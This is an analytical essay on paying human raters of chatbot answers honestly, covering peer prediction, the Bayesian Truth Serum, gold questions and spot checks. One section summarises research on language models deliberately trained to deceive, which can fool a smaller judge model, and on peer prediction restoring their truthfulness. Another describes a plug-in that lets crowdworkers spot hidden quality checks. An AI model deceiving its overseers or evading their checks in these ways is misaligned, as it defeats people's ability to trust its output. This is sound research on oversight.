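Shaw, Horton and Chen compared many incentive schemes for workers classifying a website's content on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. According to Faltings and colleagues, the schemes based on agreement were the most effective, and Shaw, Horton and Chen concluded that people work more objectively when they think about how others would respond. Workers were more accurate when they had a reason to think about their peers' answers and their pay also depended on those answers. They were predicting what their peers would say, but this probably helped because other people looking at the same website would mostly see what was there.

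Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words, and paid a bonus if a worker's count matched that of one randomly chosen peer. The bonus made the counts more accurate, and worked better than checking workers against known answers, even though a known answer is a better standard than a stranger's count. Part of the explanation may be that people take more care when their work matters to somebody else. Workers also improved without this bonus when Huang and Fu only told them that their answers would become the standard for evaluating others. In a second paper, they found that social pressure between workers raised accuracy further.

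Neither task gave workers an easy way to match each other's answers without doing the work. Faltings and colleagues point out that the possible answers were about equally likely, so workers had no common answer to fall back on. Faltings's team designed its own experiment to provide one.

### Counting cameras after a misleading hint

Faltings and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers a photograph of a crowd and asked how many cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones were visible. The right answer was 34. Some workers first read that previous images had contained 60 devices on average, others read that the average was 34, and the rest got no hint.

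The researchers combined these hints with five payment schemes, each designed to pay about five cents. Some workers got a flat five cents. The others got one cent plus a bonus. In two of the schemes, workers earned the bonus by giving "a reasonable count" or by coming within one of another worker's count. The other two had more complicated rules. Under the simplified Peer Truth Serum, the bonus for a match was six cents, or only one cent if the matching answer was close to the average in the hint. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, workers also had to predict other people's answers.

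Each combination ran as two batches of 50 tasks. The table shows how far the average count in each group was from 34.

| Bonus | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat pay) | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| For "a reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| For matching a peer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer Truth Serum | – | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

Paying for matches gave the smallest error when there was no hint. The false hint raised that error about tenfold, which is consistent with workers using the hint to guess others' answers. However, workers on flat pay also drifted towards 60, though they had no reason to match anybody. The Peer Truth Serum nearly removed the effect of the false hint. Its improvement over flat pay was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but its improvement over plain matching fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

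Workers under the Peer Truth Serum could have earned more by avoiding the answer 60, without counting any better. Two results suggest that they did count. Their answers peaked clearly at the true number, and workers who had read the correct hint of 34 didn't do noticeably worse under this rule, even though it paid them less for the right answer than for a wrong one that somebody else also gave.

Another reason for caution is that the error is the distance between a group's average and the truth, so a group whose wild guesses happened to cancel out would look accurate. The "reasonable count" group also did much worse with a correct hint than with none, which is hard to explain except by a few very bad counts or a different set of workers. The workers may have differed, because Faltings and colleagues ran the treatments one after another instead of assigning workers to them at random.

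They also tried a flat payment of one cent, to check whether the lower guaranteed pay had attracted a different kind of worker. The errors were 0.15 with no hint and 2.8 with the hint of 60, both slightly smaller than under the matching bonus. Paying for agreement did better only when the hint was correct. With the false hint, the error under the Peer Truth Serum was 72% lower than under one-cent flat pay and 86% lower than under five-cent flat pay.

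### What players did in the candy game

Gao and colleagues also recruited their players on Mechanical Turk. After excluding games in which someone disconnected, they had 824. In half of these, one person played alone. In the others, three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. After each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed, but they couldn't talk to each other. Each player got $1 for taking part plus her average reward per round.

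Under the first payment rule, players each earned $1.50 if they all said "M&M's", $1.20 if they all said "gummy bears", and an average of 91 cents for honesty. The share of games in which every player always said "M&M's" rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. About 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

The second rule was output agreement, which pays the same for either shared answer. Gao and colleagues had hoped that players wouldn't know which to choose. More players started out honest than under the first rule (32% compared with 16%), but 36% of games ended with everyone saying "gummy bears". Slightly more than half of the sweets (55%) were gummy bears, and players said afterwards that they had noticed this and deliberately settled on that answer.

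The researchers then tried to make empty answers unattractive by comparing each player with three others. Under the third rule, a player could always earn more by breaking away from a unanimous answer. Under the fourth, unanimity paid 15 cents and honesty an average of 50. Players mostly avoided unanimous answers, but no game under either rule ended with everyone honest. Over half the players under the third rule seem to have answered almost at random at some point, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded.

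Finally, some people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they earned nothing extra for it.

Between 15% and 20% of individual players were honest throughout under the first, third and fourth rules, compared with 67% on flat pay. The payment rule may not account for all of that difference, because the people on flat pay also couldn't see anyone else's claims and so had nobody to imitate. Comparing the 67% with the percentages of honest games would be misleading, because a game counts as honest only if all its players are. If the flat-pay players had been put into random groups of three, everyone would have been honest throughout in only about 30% of the groups.

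### Why the results differ

Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Under the first rule, the candy players took several rounds to settle on "M&M's". If Gao and colleagues had stopped after one round, they would have found players settled on that answer in only 8% of games, and might have called the rule a partial success. The camera counters each did one photograph, so they had no chance to learn what their peers did. Faltings and colleagues raise repetition as an objection to the candy game, which they consider far from normal crowdwork.

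The tasks also differed in how much effort honesty took. A candy player could see her sweet on the screen, so honesty took no effort and the payment rule could only give her reasons to misreport. A worker who has to count nouns or cameras may be tempted not to bother, and a bonus for matching gives her a reason to count. Based on their own results, Gao and colleagues similarly think peer prediction is better suited to tasks where telling the truth takes much more effort than acting strategically.

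The amount of money at stake may have mattered too. A player who settled on "M&M's" could earn a bonus 59 cents higher than the average for honest play, in a game that typically lasted five minutes. The camera counters stood to earn only a few cents, hardly enough to justify working out a strategy.

The researchers also described the tasks very differently. Mechanical Turk workers tend to associate misreporting with rejection or punishment, so Gao and colleagues took care to tell players that they could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Payment could therefore influence people more than it can in a job where the employer asks for the truth. These instructions can't be the whole explanation, since most people on flat pay were honest anyway.

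Crowdworkers seem to need an easy shared answer to collude. The candy players had only two possible answers, and one was usually a little more common or better paid. When the rules made a profitable shared answer hard to find, the players stopped coordinating but didn't become honest. The noun counters had no obvious number to settle on, while a single misleading sentence gave the camera counters one.

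Raters who compare chatbot answers resemble the candy players in some of these respects. They make the same two-way choice again and again, and the longer answer is an obvious one to agree on. But like the camera counters, they have to work to judge honestly, and they usually can't see what their peers chose. A bonus for matching might therefore make raters more careful at first but gradually teach them to pick the longer answer. None of the four experiments seems to have followed the same workers for long enough to find out.

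### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying raters for agreeing more often on the same item than on different items. This removes the reward for answers that don't depend on the item being rated.

Suppose Dana and Eli both mark one chatbot answer as accurate or inaccurate. Each also marks a second answer that the other doesn't see, and neither knows which answer they share. The company gives them a point if their marks on the shared answer match, and takes away a point if Dana's mark on her other answer matches Eli's mark on his. Marks on two unrelated answers can match only by chance or because both raters favour the same mark, so the subtraction removes the points they would have earned that way.

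In the worked case, 70% of the fluent answers are accurate. Each rater reads an answer correctly 90% of the time, and the raters' errors are independent.

| What both raters do | Match on the shared answer | Match on different answers | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 82% | 55% | 0.27 |
| Always mark "accurate" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they think | 82% | 55% | 0.27 |

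If Dana alone marks everything "accurate" while Eli is honest, she matches him 66% of the time on both shared and unshared answers, so she also earns nothing on average. The only other strategy in the table that pays the same as honesty is for both raters to reverse every mark, which is hard to arrange.

The method needs raters who are right more than half the time. It also works less well when there are more than two possible marks. On a five-point scale, a 4 from one rater and a 5 from another may reflect the same opinion, but a rule that rewards only exact matches treats them as a disagreement. Shnayder and colleagues extended the method in 2016 by rewarding any pair of marks that occurs more often on the same item than on different items.

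Raters can still defeat the correction by using a shared cue that varies between items. If half the answers in a batch are long and both raters mark only the long ones "accurate", they match on every shared answer and on half of the others. This earns them 0.50, nearly twice the reward for honesty. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that when raters can use cues that take so little effort to check, no rule can guarantee in general that honesty pays best if it relies on peers alone and is designed without knowing how their judgements are related.

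The rule might also be hard to explain to workers. Dana will sometimes lose a point because her mark on one answer happened to match Eli's mark on a different answer that she never saw. Workers who can't follow the payment table might give up on it, as candy players apparently did with the third payment rule.

### Asking for an answer and a forecast

A rater who predicts her peers gives one answer that mixes what she thinks is true with what she thinks others will say. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, each person reports these separately, giving her own answer and estimating what share of people will give each answer.

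The rule rewards an answer for being more common than people forecast. Its score is

ln(actual share giving the answer / forecast share),

where the forecast share is the geometric mean of everyone's estimates. A second score rewards each person for an accurate forecast.

This works because people's own opinions influence what they expect of others. Someone who liked a film tends to expect more people to like it than someone who hated it does. She should therefore think that the crowd underestimates how many people share her view, so her honest answer has the highest expected score.

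The same information can reveal the right answer even when most people are wrong. Gao and colleagues mention that Prelec and Seung used the method for this in 2006. Prelec, Seung and McCoy published a simple version in 2017, which selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is the state's largest and most famous city.

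Suppose 65 people out of 100 say yes and 35 say no. Those who say yes don't suspect a catch, so they expect 90% of people to agree with them. Those who say no mostly know about Harrisburg and how easy the mistake is, so they expect 75% of people to say yes. The average forecast is then about 85% for yes and 15% for no. Because 35% actually say no, more than twice the forecast, the rule picks "no" even though nearly two thirds of the group said yes.

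With the same made-up figures, a person who says "no" scores about 0.93 for her answer, and one who says "yes" scores −0.26. The informed minority also forecasts better, since its 75% is closer to the true 65% than the majority's 90%. Under output agreement, a person who knows about Harrisburg would do better to say "yes", because she would match a random other person 65% of the time instead of 35%. Under Prelec's rule, she can use her knowledge of the common mistake in her forecast and still give the right answer as her own.

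However, a minority can be larger than predicted and still be wrong. Suppose 12% of people believe a false rumour and expect 30% of others to believe it, while the other 88% have barely heard of it and expect 5% to believe it. The average forecast is 8%, so the rumour is more popular than predicted and the rule would pick it. The method relies on people who know the truth also knowing more about what others think, which is plausible for state capitals but less so for fringe beliefs.

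Experiments on paying people this way have had mixed results. In 2012, John and colleagues surveyed psychologists anonymously about whether they had used questionable research practices. Gao and colleagues report that more of them admitted to doing so when the Bayesian Truth Serum rewarded honesty. People rarely have a reason to confess to something they didn't do, so the extra admissions were probably true.

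In the camera-counting experiment, by contrast, the Bayesian Truth Serum gave the worst results in two of the three hint conditions and nearly the worst in the third. The share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who thought the instructions were clear fell from 95% to 78%. Faltings and colleagues had borrowed the explanation from Shaw, Horton and Chen, whose workers had seemed to benefit from thinking about their peers. It is fairly natural to forecast how others will classify a website, but few people have any idea how a hundred strangers' counts of cameras will be distributed.

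A company with a biased reviewer could use the idea without the formula by asking a rater for both her own judgement and a forecast of the reviewer's verdict, and paying her only for the forecast. She would then have no reason to distort her own judgement, but also little reason to put effort into it. If her forecasts and judgements differed mainly on fluent answers, the company would know to check how the reviewer treats fluent answers.

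### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to AI systems whose answers are too hard for people or weaker models to check. Several language models answer the same question. Another model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. An empty answer scores zero because it doesn't help the expert predict anything. The reasoning, as in the Philadelphia example, is that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong.

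The paper reports that this training restored most of the truthfulness a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive, even though the expert was about one sixtieth of the model's size. A model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. The paper claims that peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times larger.

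Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, provided that all the models start from the same beliefs. For large and varied groups of models that start from different beliefs, a second theorem shows only that honesty is approximately an equilibrium. But the proofs assume that each model has only one private answer per question, an assumption that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown criticise in earlier guarantees. Language models trained on much of the same text may share misconceptions, and a shared misconception can help the expert predict another model's answer just as well as the truth would.

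## Annotators tested with hidden gold questions and spot checks

Raters who all give long answers higher ratings will agree with one another, and so will raters who all know the subject. A payment rule that only compares raters with each other can't reliably distinguish these groups. To do that, a company has to compare some ratings with a judgement that doesn't come from the raters. It can hide gold questions in the ordinary work or run spot checks, in which a trusted evaluator re-judges a random sample of a rater's completed work.

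If the trusted answers are correct, hidden gold questions and spot checks both give a rater a reason to read each item and report what she finds, whatever her reviewer or the other raters would say.

### A cue that everyone can see for free

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) models students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort and gives her a useful but imperfect idea of its quality, or glance at its length, which takes no effort and looks the same to every student. In the simplest version of the model, length is unrelated to quality.

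The later version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, allows the cue that graders can observe without effort to be loosely related to quality, as length often is. It also considers whether a large class could agree on one superficial feature. Students might not need to, because those who combine length, spelling and vocabulary could give similar grades anyway.

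A short proof shows that no peer-only rule can guarantee that careful reading leaves students best off. Suppose careful readers pass half the essays and any two of them agree on 82%. Now imagine a class in which glancing produces the same pattern of grades. The payment rule uses only the grades, so it must pay the same in both cases. Careful reading takes effort and glancing doesn't, so every student is better off if they all glance. The proof covers only rules whose designer doesn't know what pattern careful reading produces in this class.

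Crowdworkers can now use a language model's answers as a cue, which works much better than length and takes little effort. Workers who paste the same question into similar chatbots will agree with one another without having thought about it. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) treats the model's answers as a signal that many workers can copy, and proposes scoring workers on the information their answers add to it. A company can compute this score because it can ask a chatbot too. It could also measure how often raters agree among answers of similar length. But it has to think of the cue first, and raters may be using one that it hasn't noticed.

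### Paying only on random checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown then give the teacher some trusted graders, such as teaching assistants, who can each mark a few essays. With probability p, an assistant marks the same essay as the student, and the student's reward depends on how well the two marks match. The simplest scheme pays her a flat amount for every unchecked essay. She then has a reason to read carefully if

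p × (expected reward for reading − expected reward for glancing) > cost of reading,

where both rewards are for an essay that the assistant checks.

For example, suppose half the essays deserve to pass and half are long, but length is unrelated to whether an essay deserves to pass. Careful students and the assistants are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A careful student then matches the assistant on 82% of essays, while a student who passes only the long essays matches on 50%. If a match on a checked essay is worth $1 to a student and she values the effort of reading at 8 cents per essay, she does best to read carefully when the assistants check more than 25% of essays (0.08/0.32), whatever her classmates do.

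If the teacher replaced the flat payment for the other 75% of essays with $1 each time two students matched, students could earn more by going by length than by reading. If everyone reads, each student earns 74 cents per essay after the cost of reading. If everyone goes by length, each gets $1 on unchecked essays and an average of 50 cents on checked ones, which comes to 87.5 cents per essay when 25% are checked. The teacher would have to check 52% of essays before reading paid better.

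The peer payments make matters worse because they reward students for doing what the others do. Checks then have to outweigh the money students earn by all glancing, whereas under flat pay they only have to outweigh the effort of reading. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove this for any peer rule under which, if reading took no effort and nobody were checked, glancing would be an equilibrium that pays everyone better than honesty. They show that, under fairly natural assumptions, all the general-purpose peer rules they know of meet this condition.

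The comparison is somewhat harsh on peer prediction. In the example, peer payments make reading an equilibrium even without checks, since a student whose classmates all read would earn less by glancing. The theorem also requires reading to be the habit that pays everyone best. A teacher who trusts her students to start out honest may not need that, although most of the candy players in the earlier experiment didn't stay honest.

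The flat scheme has some practical support. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system of this kind, which they introduced in 2015, worked well over three years in a large class. They also describe an alternative by de Alfaro and colleagues, who arrange students in a tree. Trusted graders check only the students at the top, and students in each lower layer earn their reward by agreeing with the layer above. If the top layer is honest, the next layer has a reason to be honest too, and the same holds for each layer below. This resembles checking the middle reviewer in the worked case so that the raters under him stay honest, but every student has to know which layer she is in.

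### When the trusted grader also likes long essays

The assistants in this model make mistakes but are unbiased. The model also assumes that a student who knows she will be checked prefers reading to glancing. Both assumptions matter more than how often the assistants are right.

Suppose an assistant judges 40% of essays by their length and reads the rest carefully, and is right 74% of the time. A student who reads carefully matches him on 69% of essays, and one who judges by length matches him on 70%. Each check therefore slightly rewards students for not reading, and neither more checks nor larger rewards will help. Another assistant is right 75% of the time and makes his errors at random. He is hardly more accurate, but a careful student matches him on 70% of essays and one who judges by length on only 50%, so the teacher can keep students reading carefully by checking 40% of the essays.

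A smaller bias still makes checking more expensive:

| Share of essays the assistant marks by length | Share of essays the teacher must check |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 30% | Not enough even at 100% |

At 30%, the teacher could still make the scheme work by paying more than $1 for a match, but above 39%, no payment for matching would be large enough.

If the assistants' preference for length is obvious enough for students to exploit, the teacher might notice it too. A preference that she shares is probably more dangerous, because she will then think the assistants' marks are sound and the glancing students are good graders.

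### Does peer prediction really make things worse?

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to refute or at least qualify the claim in the 2016 paper's subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". They measure a peer rule by the share of tasks that an ideal spot-checker, who knows the true answers, would have to check to motivate raters equally well. They define motivating raters well as getting a given level of effort for a small total payment. A score of 1 means the peer rule is as good as checking every task, and 0 means it is no better than paying at random.

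In one simulation, 50 raters each labelled 50 items in one of four categories, with five raters to an item and error rates taken from a real Mechanical Turk dataset. The raters competed in a tournament that paid each one according to how many others she outscored. When everyone made an effort of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, output agreement, which compares a rater's labels with a peer's, motivated raters better than an ideal check of 60% of the items. A peer's label is less reliable than the true answer, but the company has a peer's label for every item. When everyone made little effort, peer rules did badly because the peers' labels were mostly noise.

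Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three differences. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown add up rewards item by item, although a tournament usually gets more effort from raters for the same money. They also hold the reward for a checked match fixed, even though raising it reduces the number of checks needed. And they assume that raters who make no effort all see the same cue.

In the essay example, paying $4 for a checked match instead of $1 cuts the share of essays that must be checked from 25% to about 6%, while the average cost per essay stays at about 20 cents. Students bear more risk, because most of their pay then depends on a few essays. The scheme without peer payments still needs fewer checks at the higher reward, since the version with peer payments needs about 18%.

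The third difference seems to matter most. In the simulation, raters who make no effort pick categories at random, so they rarely agree. But if they all follow the same cue, they agree more than careful raters do, and peer comparison loses its whole advantage. Xu and colleagues concede that this is potentially a very strong criticism of peer prediction, because such cues are common. They give the example of people labeling chatbot answers, who find it much easier to judge how authoritative an answer sounds than whether it is true.

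Their simulation also assumes that raters report what they see, so it leaves out raters who read carefully and then report something else. They mention that a tournament may itself give raters a reason to misreport, since someone who needs to come first may do better by gambling.

A company can easily find lazy raters by comparing raters with one another if the lazy ones click at random. If they all choose the longer or more confident answer, the company needs outside checks.

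### Gold questions for chatbot preferences

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that buys comparisons of chatbot answers. The company can't see how much effort a rater makes, so it estimates her effort from her answers to n gold questions and pays a bonus on top of her base wage if the estimate is high enough.

In one version of the model, the rater judges a share θ of the items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If θ is 0.8, she is right on about 90% of questions that have a clear answer. If she needs 80% on the gold questions to get the bonus, she passes about 97% of the time when there are 25 of them. With 100, she would pass more than 99.9% of the time if she kept working the same way.

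But she has no reason to go on working as before. With 100 questions, she can let θ fall to about 0.72 and still pass 97% of the time. The company can respond by raising the pass mark, which brings back the risk that a good rater fails by bad luck. Liu and colleagues prove that because raters adjust in this way, the gap between what the company gets and what it would get if it could see her effort shrinks only in proportion to

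1 / √(n log n).

If a rater's effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging her would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions. Under the slower rate, going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts the gap by a bit more than half. The paper suggests using between a few tens and about a hundred.

It also derives two criteria for a good gold question. The answer should be highly certain, because otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the rater has a different opinion. The question should also look like the ordinary ones, so that the rater treats both alike. To find such questions cheaply, the researchers ran a reward model over existing comparisons and kept those where it was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, for the most confident tenth of comparisons, the model's choice matched the recorded preference over 90% of the time.

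They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to choose the safer of two chatbot answers. Each person did nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both right. Half the participants got real gold questions that the reward model had helped to select. For the other half, the same two questions included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus", a common attention check in surveys.

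| Gold questions | Accuracy on other questions if both gold answers were right | If at least one was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The questions that looked ordinary separated careful participants from careless ones better, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Each person answered only seven other questions, so one mistake lowers their accuracy by 14 points, and a four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. With two gold questions, someone who guesses will pass a quarter of the time. Since everyone was offered the bonus, the experiment can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

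The model also assumes that raters either make the effort to judge properly or toss a coin. It leaves out the rater who reads both answers closely, decides that the shorter one is better, and then picks the longer one to please her reviewer. Gold questions might catch her too, but only if they include cases where her reviewer's taste leads to the wrong answer.

### How raters recognise gold questions

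In the worked case, a rater who could pick out the truth-based checks had no reason to be honest on anything else. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) shows how she might do so. Crowdworkers labelling images for the paper had to score at least 85% on an entry exam. After that, one task in ten was a gold question, and wrong answers to these got a worker blocked. The gold questions used about 2,000 images, roughly 2% of the total, so each gold image came up about five times as often as an ordinary one. A worker limited to 200 tasks a day would hardly notice this alone, but a group that pooled its records could.

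Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in for such a group. It shares information through a server and flags likely gold questions, even if the requester randomises the questions or generates them with a program. Workers who used it spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. This is reassuring about workers who might slack off, but less so about raters who want to please a biased reviewer, because they can work equally hard on every item and use the flags only to decide when to be honest.

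Raters who are unsure which questions are gold still have a reason to take care. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses people who check an AI system's output after their employer has planted errors in some of it. It argues that the incentive to check carefully fails completely only if they can identify the planted items perfectly before making any effort. Even a slightly artificial error can preserve that incentive if finding it takes the same careful reading as finding a real one.

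Gold questions become less effective even if raters recognize only some of them. Suppose 10% of items are gold and a rater can spot four out of five of them. Among the items that look ordinary to her, only about 2% are gold. To keep her equally careful on those, the company would have to make each gold question count between four and five times as much, which would mean a heavy penalty for an honest mistake.

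### Easy questions and disputed ones

Gold questions tend to be easy because their answers must be highly certain. Liu and colleagues chose gold questions on which a reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%. In one, a user wants help using social media to hurt an ex-partner. One reply explains how to do it and the other advises against it, and any reviewer would presumably prefer the second. A rater can get this right whether she judges the replies herself or predicts her reviewer's choice.

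The same paper gives examples of comparisons with no clear answer, such as two long and rather similar replies about the history of the bed. A rater with no strong view might well choose the reply she thinks her reviewer would prefer. The company can't use this comparison as a gold question because it doesn't know the right answer either.

An annotator can therefore get a perfect score on easy gold questions and still defer completely to reviewers on everything else. A perfect score does rule out random clicking, but it may not rule out copying from a chatbot, since chatbots probably get easy questions right.

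Questions between these extremes have a definite answer, but people often get them wrong because something distracts them. Examples are the question about the capital of Pennsylvania and a fluent paragraph with a false date in the middle. These are the most useful gold questions for detecting raters who predict their reviewers, but a company that selects questions by how much its reviewers agree will tend to discard them or record the wrong answer as correct.

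### When the reviewers write the answers

Companies often ask their most experienced reviewers to write the gold answers. Suppose a company has three such reviewers. Like the reviewer in the worked case, each accepts 95% of accurate fluent answers and 60% of inaccurate ones, and their errors are independent. To be safe, the company keeps only answers on which all three agree.

The company starts with 1,000 fluent answers, of which 700 are accurate. All three reviewers accept about 600 of the accurate answers and 65 of the inaccurate ones. They unanimously reject only 19, nearly all of them inaccurate. The company uses these 684 answers as gold questions and marks 665 of them "accurate". That label is wrong for 65 of the 84 inaccurate answers in the set, even though three experienced reviewers agreed on every label.

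Suppose one rater reads carefully and is right 90% of the time, but scores about 82% on the gold questions. Another accepts every fluent answer without reading it and scores 97%. If the pass mark is 90%, the company will probably dismiss the careful rater and keep the one who doesn't read. Adding these gold questions to the careful rater's score can't make her any better off for being honest, because they reward accepting fluent answers, as the reviewers' ordinary verdicts do.

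Adding reviewers doesn't help, because each one accepts a false but fluent answer more than half the time. A majority vote of three reviewers accepts 65% of these answers, and a majority vote of five accepts 68%.

Using equal numbers of "accurate" and "inaccurate" gold questions would help, as balancing the score did in the worked case. The rater who accepts everything would get 50%, and the careful rater about 86%. But each 1,000 fluent answers yield only 19 unanimous rejections, so most of the reviewers' 3,000 verdicts would go unused. In practice, those 19 would probably contain the most glaring errors, so a rater could score very well by rejecting only those and accepting everything else that reads well.

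Choosing gold questions with a reward model can cause the same problem. If the people whose ratings trained the model preferred fluent answers, its confidence may be highest when one answer is fluent and the other clumsy. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the questions the model selects, which helps if the experts don't share that preference.

### Where else the answers can come from

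Some answers can be checked independently, such as whether a program passes its tests, whether a sum is right, or which year a bridge opened according to the town archive. These are the most trustworthy gold answers and often the cheapest, but they cover only part of most jobs. A rater who notices that every question about a date is a gold question will be careful about dates and may be less careful about everything else.

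A company can also create gold questions by planting errors. It takes a fluent answer that somebody has verified, changes one fact, and gives the two versions to different raters, so one verification yields two gold questions. The company knows the altered version is wrong, and the prose is as polished as before, so a reviewer who favors fluency tends to accept it. However, planted errors may not resemble the errors chatbots make. Changing a date is easy, but planting a subtle misreading of a medical study is much harder.

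To find natural errors, the company needs outside experts who have more time and better sources than the reviewers and who can't see the reviewers' verdicts. They should mainly check answers that the reviewers accepted. In the worked case, about 21% of the fluent answers that the reviewer accepts are inaccurate, so the experts will find roughly one inaccurate answer in every five they check. If a check costs $10, each gold question made from a natural error costs nearly $50. Good prose can sway experts too, so it would be sensible for them to check the facts in an answer one at a time instead of judging the whole.

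These questions are more effective checks than ordinary ones. In the worked case, truth-based checks had to make up 37% of the score for honest raters to score higher, assuming the company picked the checks at random from all fluent answers. If the company uses only false fluent answers as checks, a rater who accepts everything gets them all wrong, while an honest one gets 90% right. Honest raters then score higher once the checks make up about 12% of the score. The company should probably include some accurate fluent answers too, or raters who get feedback may learn to distrust anything well written.

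Whoever sets a policy should write the gold answers to questions about it. Questions of personal preference have no gold answers, so on those the company can test only whether a rater is paying attention, and it shouldn't call the result her accuracy.

### Keeping gold questions hidden

Gold questions require fewer expert judgements than spot checks because a company can reuse them. If 100 raters each need 20 checks a month, spot checks require 2,000 expert judgements, while gold questions require only 200 if each goes to ten raters. But every reuse gives raters another chance to recognise the question and tell each other about it. A company can reduce this risk by retiring questions after a few uses and by showing each one no more often than an ordinary item, though both measures require it to write more questions.

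A rater can't recognise a spot check, because the company can choose the item after she has finished, so every item carries the same risk of being checked. Random spot checks also cover disputed and awkward items in proportion to how often they occur, whereas gold questions are selected for their clear answers. Spot checks cost more, and the trusted evaluator will sometimes be unsure of the answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that a company might save money by making the chance of a check depend on what raters report. For instance, it could check more often when all the raters accept a fluent answer, since a shared bias would show up there.

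Keeping gold questions secret also makes it harder to teach raters. A rater who learns which gold question she got wrong, and why, can improve, but she can then recognise that question and describe it to her colleagues. Some companies may do better with visible gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested this on tasks such as marking the objects in a picture, which a worker can do quickly or thoroughly. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards maintained quality better than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further.

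Visible gold questions probably work best on raters who misunderstand the task or have become careless. They can't catch a rater who is deliberately predicting her reviewer, because she can answer the visible questions honestly and still predict her reviewer on the rest.
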